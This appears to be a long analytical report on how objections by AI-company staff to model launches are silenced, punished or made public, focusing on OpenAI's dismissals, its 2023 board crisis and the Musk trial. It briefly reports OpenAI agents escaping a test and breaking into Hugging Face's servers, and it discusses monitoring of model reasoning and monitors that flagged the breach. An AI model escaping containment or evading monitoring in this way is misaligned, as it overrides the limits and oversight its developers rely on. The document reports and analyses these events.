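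Barnes's other two reasons would also have applied after the release. One was the companies' informal power, since they can become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The other was that many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton added that most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

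Other explanations are harder to separate from confidentiality because they would also produce plenty of general alarm and few specific cases. Many former employees may never have objected to a launch, and those who had may have felt that a two-year-old dispute about a retired model wasn't worth reopening. A company could test the role of confidentiality more cleanly by letting former staff describe their objections once it had fixed the weaknesses involved. If hardly anyone came forward, confidentiality would look much less important.

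The evidence still suggests that confidentiality terms, more than nondisparagement terms, explain what former employees leave unsaid. Two years after OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clause, the biggest change in the public record is that people who used to say nothing now say they are worried. Anthropic's written promise has the same limit. It protects a former employee who says publicly that the biology safeguards were too weak, but it doesn't cover confidentiality, so that person may still need the company's permission to disclose the number that would prove it.

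## What happens to current staff who press an objection?

Confidentiality rules bind both current and former employees, but current employees can also lose their jobs. AI companies don't publish figures on what happens to staff who object, so the public evidence consists mainly of a few disputed dismissals. The three best known were at OpenAI, which denied in each case that the employee's safety concerns were the reason. Only one involved an objection to a particular launch, that of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT.

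### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024 The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier, so an outsider could suspect a political motive as easily as a dispute about safety.

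Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which the newsletter thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and its research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He said the HR department gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He added that the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and security and about his team's loyalty before dismissing him.

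Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI considered part of it confidential. The company told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

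Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can send the board an unwelcome memo and separately break a rule about outside documents, and a manager who resents the memo may then enforce the rule more strictly than usual. An outsider would need to read the document and know how OpenAI treated other people who sent drafts to friends in the field. If he described the HR warning accurately, it is the more troubling part, because only the board can overrule the chief executive. But the concern he escalated was about espionage, and no launch depended on it.

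### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she worried about harm to users, doubted the company could keep adult content from teenagers, and thought its defences against child-exploitation material were too weak.

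OpenAI had dismissed her in January. According to radio station KFGO's summary of the Journal's story, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

Beiermeister objected to a specific product before its release and gave reasons that others could check, for instance by measuring how often the age filter mistook a teenager for an adult. She could draw little support from OpenAI's main safety framework because it has no category for sexual content.

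The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the product indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. This makes her objection look better, but it does little to explain why she lost her job. A company can agree with someone's argument and still have a good reason to dismiss them. Managers who want a critic gone can also seize on an unfounded complaint that a colleague made for reasons unrelated to the product. The most useful evidence would be the date of the complaint, what the investigators found and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints before. All of this is confidential, partly to protect the man who complained.

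### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The dismissals followed a breach in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, six days of access to investigate. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for this work and Mikita Balesni also took part. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

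A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They defended their conduct in the letter, and each described the dismissal on social media, where they reported different reasons for it.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
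|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |

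Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra models, which supposedly made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

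The next day, OpenAI blamed a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI didn't say publicly what information any of them had mishandled.

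According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their use of disappearing messages is weak evidence either way, because both people who leak secrets and people who worry about hackers use them. Now that the messages are gone, they can't show whether the researchers leaked anything.

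This dispute was about monitoring and dealings with METR and other outsiders, not a single launch. In their letter, the researchers argued against developments that would make models harder to monitor, which could affect every future release, but they didn't ask OpenAI to hold back Astra or any other named model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of four evaluators to work inside the company.

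### Why outsiders can't tell who is right

A dismissed employee can post a short account within hours, but the company has to consider privacy and defamation law, and describing a leak precisely may spread it further. OpenAI therefore had legitimate reasons to be vague, but an employer that had invented a pretext would be vague too. The former employees are also constrained, because the document that would clear them may be confidential.

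The same act can also be a leak or a safety disclosure, depending on who authorised it. Suppose the engineer from earlier emails METR the test results for the biology filter. If METR is reviewing the filter at the company's request, this is ordinary work. If METR's contract covers only cyberattacks, the same email is a breach of confidentiality, even though the engineer's motive and the benefit to the public haven't changed. The difference is hardest to tell when the rules are new. Korbak and colleagues wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time".

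OpenAI also has real secrets to protect. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue in the researchers' case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could be useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service and, for different reasons, to a safety researcher. A company that has just found a listening device in a meeting room may also start enforcing rules it used to ignore, and an honest employee who kept to the old habits would then look guilty.

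To prove retaliation in California, an employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for a legitimate reason. This test is fairly generous to employees, but it helps only those whose report the law protects. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI whom Nolan quotes, explained that California law generally protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected, and withheld judgement on the dismissals until more was known.

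Outsiders don't have a court's access to the files, so they tend to rely on the fact that someone objected and then lost their job. That timing alone is poor evidence. Suppose a company dismisses 1% of its staff each year for breaking information rules, and 200 of its employees have pressed safety objections. If objecting made no difference, the company would still dismiss about 2 of the 200 in a typical year, and both cases might make the news. Chance alone would produce 4 or more dismissals about one year in seven. Safety staff also talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break the rules by accident.

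A comparison with other staff would be more informative. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if thirty employees had used disappearing messages with outside contacts and the company had dismissed only the three who argued about monitoring, but much stronger if it had dismissed everyone it caught. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Those are sensible questions, but the members of Congress would also need to know how many people did the same things and kept their jobs.

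### What the remaining staff learn

When staff can't tell why a colleague lost their job, they have to guess what could get them dismissed too. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak, with everyone "guessing where the line is". They are well placed to know, since they had worked with these people until the week before, but they are also in a dispute with the company. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo made a related complaint to Fortune (2024), saying that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

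In July 2026, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development, according to the researchers' letter. But the petition was about the whole industry, not a particular launch, and signing it alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than being the only engineer who wants to delay one.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that people hold back even when nobody has been punished. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and that managers encourage this belief, often without meaning to, because they dislike negative feedback and assume they know best. The paper was theoretical and presented no new data. In later interviews by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, people most often said they kept quiet because they feared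 being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the unspoken rules behind such decisions in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They began with 190 interviews at a large technology company, and used three further studies to check whether other workers held the same beliefs and whether the beliefs helped to explain silence. They found five:

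- The boss probably feels attached to the current way of doing things, so criticism of it will sound personal.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- It is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

These beliefs helped explain why people kept quiet, even after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and managers' behavior. People seem to bring the beliefs from earlier jobs, and perhaps from school, so a new employee at a tolerant company may follow them for years without testing them. An objection to an AI launch can go against all five at once. The engineer with four failures in 50 has little data and no finished fix, and may have to interrupt a launch meeting or go over a manager's head to be heard in time.

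Safety researchers may be readier to speak up than the people in these studies, but they may also have more to lose. For example, a researcher with $3 million in unvested equity who thinks that pressing an objection raises the chance of dismissal by two percentage points would face an expected loss of $60,000 (0.02 × $3 million), for a delay that would mostly benefit strangers. One well-publicised dismissal could easily raise that estimate to five points and the expected loss to $150,000. Fear of retaliation could deter staff even if the company never retaliated against anyone.

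### Silence without fear

Employees may keep an objection private for admirable reasons, though fear gets most of the attention. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to argue. The people who care most about quality may also be among the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

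Hirschman's loyal member is therefore vocal inside the organisation. A researcher who believes in a company's mission might argue fiercely with the head of safety and then defend the company to a journalist, and an outsider would see only the second conversation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni remained loyal in this sense even after their dismissal, writing that they were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team and asking former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Outsiders can observe exit much more easily, though they may learn only that someone has left.

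Trust in colleagues also keeps people quiet. The engineer may assume that the head of safety has seen the four failures and knows something reassuring, such as a second filter that catches the same requests. This assumption is usually reasonable, and a company where everyone rechecked everyone else's work would get very little done. It fails when everyone who has seen the test results believes somebody else is dealing with them.

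Other people stay quiet because they want to keep their influence. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia policy in the US government, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), which Hirschman drew on. Officials who doubted the war gave way on one decision to stay "effective" on the next, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap. The government also gave known doubters a comfortable role. They could state their objections at meetings, which eased their consciences and let everyone else feel they had heard both sides. Because the doubters' views were predictable, they were easy to discount.

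If a company's head of safety asks for more time before every launch, the chief executive may learn to expect the request and discount it. If the head of safety saves objections for the worst cases, each one carries more weight, but several doubtful launches will go ahead without protest. The second strategy may well be better, but it requires discretion, because an executive who reads about a private disagreement in the newspaper is less likely to have another. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a discreet adviser who changes decisions from one who has stopped trying. Advisers may also find it hard to tell which they are, because they can always tell themselves that a later launch will matter more.

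### When companies listen

Companies often turn down an objection without punishing anyone. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report that the House Democrats cited. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin also reports that when OpenAI later ran its new monitors over a replay of the breach, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, but the result suggests that what the two employees asked for would have helped. OpenAI didn't mention their warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar about the breach in August.

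There is some evidence that companies give way to staff objections. OpenAI shelved adult mode after concerns among its staff, though investors' doubts may have mattered more. It also accepted, at least on paper, the recommendations of the three researchers it had just dismissed. Cases in which a company gives way are the least likely to become public.

The best-documented case of staff objections succeeding at a large AI company involved a contract rather than a model. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, though it dropped that pledge in 2025. The employees had months to organise, and everyone at Google could understand the objection without seeing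 test results. An engineer who finds a faulty safety filter four days before a launch has neither advantage, and would probably break a confidentiality rule by explaining the problem that widely.

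## What happened when the conflict reached a board?

An employee whose managers have rejected an objection can still take it to the board of directors, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, on Friday, November 17, 2023, and had agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday. This is the best-documented case of a board that stopped trusting the person who makes launch decisions, though the directors were not acting on an objection to any one launch.

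### Five days in November

On paper, this board was unusually well placed to act on a safety concern. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, and its announcement of the firing called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). Most of the directors were independent and held no equity, so they had nothing to gain from launching a model early. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. The other four directors decided to fire Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, from a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

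When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no example, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he had misled the board about a dangerous model, a business deal or something personal.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted Altman back and the directors gone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter, which called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and noted that Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Sutskever, who had supported the firing three days earlier, also signed. On Tuesday the board gave in. Toner and McCauley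 left, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

A letter signed by 97% of the staff shows how isolated the directors were. It is weaker evidence of what each signatory believed, because the staff's jobs and equity were at risk and a missing name would have been conspicuous. Anyone who privately thought the directors had a point about safety also had no published argument to defend.

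### Was the firing about safety?

The best evidence, which comes from people on different sides of the conflict, suggests that the directors had not seen anything frightening in OpenAI's research, though many outsiders assumed they had.

Before taking the job of interim chief executive that weekend, Emmett Shear asked the directors why they had fired Altman. In a public post, Shear (2023) wrote that they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had an obvious interest in calming the staff, but he owed his position to the directors who had fired Altman, so he had little reason to help Altman by hiding a safety dispute. Someone replied to ask what the reason was, "for humanity", but got no answer in the thread.

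In a May 2024 interview, Toner also disputed speculation that a technical advance had scared the board, Fortune (2024) reported. She blamed a pattern of dishonesty that had worn away the directors' trust over years.

The most thorough inquiry came from WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

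- The old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It followed a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman.
- The directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- They had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

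These findings make it harder to present the crisis as a safety rebellion. They are also slightly awkward for OpenAI, which had to report that the directors who fired its chief executive had described their reasons accurately. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith.

OpenAI never published the report itself, so outsiders don't know which documents persuaded WilmerHale, or whether its lawyers examined what Altman had told directors about safety reviews. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed away would have embarrassed them. OpenAI had decent reasons to keep the report confidential. Witnesses may have spoken on the understanding that their words would stay private, and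 some of the documents probably contained trade secrets. But the company could have published a few pages on how it had handled launch reviews without exposing either.

A director may believe that every model OpenAI has released is safe and still be alarmed to learn that the chief executive gave a false account of how the company checked them. That complaint is about candour, as WilmerHale concluded, rather than "product safety", but it bears directly on whether a board can hear dissent about a launch. Evidence that has emerged since 2023 suggests that some of the directors' distrust was of this kind.

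### ChatGPT and the test in India

Toner gave her fullest early account in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". In the transcript, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left the directors with almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked.

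The accusation about safety processes matters more than the ChatGPT story. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't expect it to become so popular, so the chief executive might have thought it too minor to mention to the board. No director has said that they would have objected to the launch. But the omission does show that the board had no procedure to guarantee that it would hear about a launch, so directors could miss the chance to question one.

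The safety processes included the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo said in June 2024 that Microsoft had bypassed this committee when it tested GPT-4 in India. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short account of the extract, Altman had failed to tell the directors about the test.

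Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. If this is right, it is more serious than the silence about ChatGPT, because directors who are told that the safety committee has approved something are less likely to ask about it than directors who are told nothing. This remains a press account, though TheZvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter sympathetic to the directors, judged Hagey's article "by far the most well-researched" version of events.

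The India test came up again in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model had gone into use in India before the joint committee reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think this model had posed a huge risk. She was concerned about the company's habits, since a firm that skips a review when little is at stake may skip it again when the model is more dangerous. TechCrunch described the test as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

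### GPT-4 Turbo and the Musk trial

Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers had a tactical reason to dwell on the 2023 crisis. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that one of them, Steven Molo, told the jury about Altman, "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." The trial therefore produced much evidence about candour and much less about whether any particular model was safe to release.

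The most important document was a 52-page memo Sutskever had written for the independent directors before the firing. In a deposition (testimony under oath before trial) on October 1, 2025, he confirmed that it accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he felt "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

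One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing. It accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, about what the company lawyer Jason Kwon thought of a review by the joint committee. This is the closest thing in the crisis to dissent over a specific launch, because it involves an identified model and a disagreement over whether a particular safeguard applied.

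The evidence for it is a mixture of first-hand testimony, second-hand testimony and argument:

| Person | How they knew | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, under oath | Altman spoke to her | He told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the joint committee. She did not believe this was true. |
| Ilya Sutskever, under oath | Murati told him and supplied screenshots | He believed her at the time. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had opposed this. |
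| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | Argument in court, not evidence | Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. |

When lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). The article doesn't name the model, but the details match the episode in Sutskever's memo. Her evidence is stronger than his because she was in the conversation. She has since founded a competing AI company, so she isn't neutral. But she also told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which a witness bent on damaging him would probably have left out.

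OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed how little Sutskever knew firsthand. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had repeated a story about Altman's previous job without checking it with the executive it came from. He had also repeated an allegation about Brockman without asking Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he hadn't learned any facts that changed his view.

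Molo's version goes beyond what either witness established. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Bay City News (2026) reported. His opinion about what directors should tolerate is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review.

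Toner's deposition suggests that even a completed review might not have resolved much. She compared making AI models to alchemy and said the joint committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial. A director who heard that the committee had approved a model would therefore have learned that the committee had followed a procedure, but less about whether the model was safe.

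The directors' testimony about the firing was consistent with their public statement. Toner testified that it resulted from a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, as Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said the board had several "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and worries from senior executives.

In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's mission and corporate structure, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders can now tell which decision that dispute concerned and what the objection was. The reason for skipping the review is contested, and the testimony still doesn't make clear whether the committee eventually reviewed the model.

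### Why the directors lost

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if leaders kept the board informed. Most boards depend on leaders in this way, because directors are part-time and don't run tests. Labenz, an outside tester who tried GPT-4 before its release, encountered this problem early. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls telling OpenAI that he supported the launch, even though a late version meant to refuse dangerous requests had not refused one about killing as many people as possible. He also took his concerns to a director, who hadn't used the model.

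Suppose the engineer with the leaking biology filter writes to a director. The director can't check the filter, so she asks the chief executive, who replies that the safety committee has approved it. She has done her job if that is true, but if it is false, she will find out only if another executive risks their career by contradicting the reply. In 2023, Sutskever passed the directors such a contradiction from Murati in a file designed to disappear. By then the directors were deciding whether to believe anything Altman told them, rather than whether one model needed another review.

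A board that has lost trust in its chief executive can hardly ask him to investigate himself, which helps explain the haste and secrecy that WilmerHale criticised. But the secrecy also meant that nobody tested the evidence. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. If the directors had asked an outside lawyer to spend two weeks interviewing Kwon and Murati, they might have had a documented finding about GPT-4 Turbo to show the staff. They might also have lost the advantage of surprise, and with it their majority. Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI.

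The directors then needed to explain themselves, but had good reasons to say little. Employment lawyers generally advise against elaborating on a dismissal because it could lead to a lawsuit. Much of the directors' evidence was second-hand. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge of the company, so publishing them would have exposed her as the source.

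Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that Murati pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of Altman's firing, although she had complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If an executive who had supplied much of the evidence found the board's explanation inadequate, the hundreds of engineers who had seen none of that evidence were unlikely to side with the board.

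McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The claim was simple, and the directors' one vague sentence didn't answer it. The directors made matters worse when they met the executive team. In their letter, employees complained that the board had told leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled Toner making a remark like this. The remark is defensible as a statement about a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity, but it sounded like a threat to employees who had just learned that their jobs and equity were in danger.

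Altman might have returned even if the board had fully explained why it fired him. Murati and Sutskever knew more than almost anyone about the complaints against him, and both ended up wanting him back. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave together for jobs Microsoft had offered them. This made the threat to fire a chief executive much weaker than it looked in the company's founding documents. The board may also have become less useful to an employee with a launch objection, since the two directors who had left were among those most willing to act against Altman. Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

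### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI's later reforms partly address this problem. In March 2024, the company announced its anonymous hotline alongside the summary of WilmerHale's findings. Fortune (2024) reported that in September the company removed Altman from the board's Safety and Security Committee and gave the committee, which had previously only made recommendations, the power to delay launches. Directors who doubt a safeguard can now delay one model for a few weeks without having to remove the chief executive, a far more proportionate response to something like the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

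OpenAI has disclosed who chairs the committee and what powers it has, but there doesn't appear to be a public account of the committee delaying a launch, its members disagreeing about one, or an employee's objection reaching it and changing the result. The committee may have insisted that OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, or executives may have made that decision before the committee had to. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing each year how many launches the committee reviewed and how many it delayed, which wouldn't reveal anything to an attacker.

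## By what routes has launch dissent come out, and how late?

Between 2023 and 2026, outsiders learned of at least six cases in which people inside an AI company objected to a particular launch or its conditions. Five concerned OpenAI's models or products. For comparison, the table also includes advice from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. The last column shows which of four things outsiders learned: the decision, the objection, the reasons and the resolution.

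| Launch | Objection | Route | Months after launch | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, apparently with GPT-4, 2022 | It lacked a joint safety committee's approval | Former employee, to the press | At least 17 | Decision and objection; reasons in a 2026 trial |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Two reviewers advised blocking it | Press leak | Under 1 | All four, though accounts conflict |
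| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | An executive doubted that it could skip a safety review | Lawsuit | 24 | Decision and objection |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff complained of rushed testing | Press leak | 2 | Decision and objection; reasons and resolution in part |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt that something was off | Company post-mortem | Under 1 | Decision and resolution; the objection only vaguely |
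| Early Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against using it | Outside evaluator, in the system card | 0 | All four |
| ChatGPT's "adult mode", planned | An executive doubted the protections for users and children | Press leak | Before launch | All four |

The dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni don't appear because neither dispute was about one launch.

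Only two of the six internal objections meet all four tests, and OpenAI shelved one of the products, adult mode, before anyone could use it. Bard is therefore the only completed launch for which outsiders can follow an employee's objection from start to finish. Reporters revealed both cases. This probably isn't a coincidence, because reporters normally ask a company to respond before publishing, so their stories often include some account of what the company did about the objection.

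The share of all objections that these cases represent is much harder to estimate. As a rough guess, suppose that five large developers each made six launches a year from 2023 to 2026, or 120 in total. Outsiders know of internal dissent over four of those launches, or about 3%. (This excludes the Indian test, which was earlier, and adult mode, which never launched.) If staff objected at every launch, nearly all the dissent stayed hidden. If they objected at only one launch in ten, 12 launches had dissent, and outsiders know of it at a third of them.

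### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone build a bioweapon. OpenAI had promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. But leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

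Three people described this to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

The employees objected more to the procedure than to the model. Many of them expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new safety protocol as an afterthought. Their complaint is still serious, because a company that rushes its tests when it expects good results may do the same when the results would have been bad. But the Post's sources didn't identify a danger that another week of testing would have uncovered, and outsiders don't know who heard the complaints or what they said in response.

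OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". He said the team's feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again." Held said the company would allow more time in future.

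The same team member described a plan that makes the launch look less reckless. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The plan was a sensible way to keep a fixed launch date while the test results were uncertain, but it depended on somebody recognising an alarming result in time, and the team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

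According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, also tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They started about two months before the launch and were still working six weeks after it.

### How the lawsuits retold it

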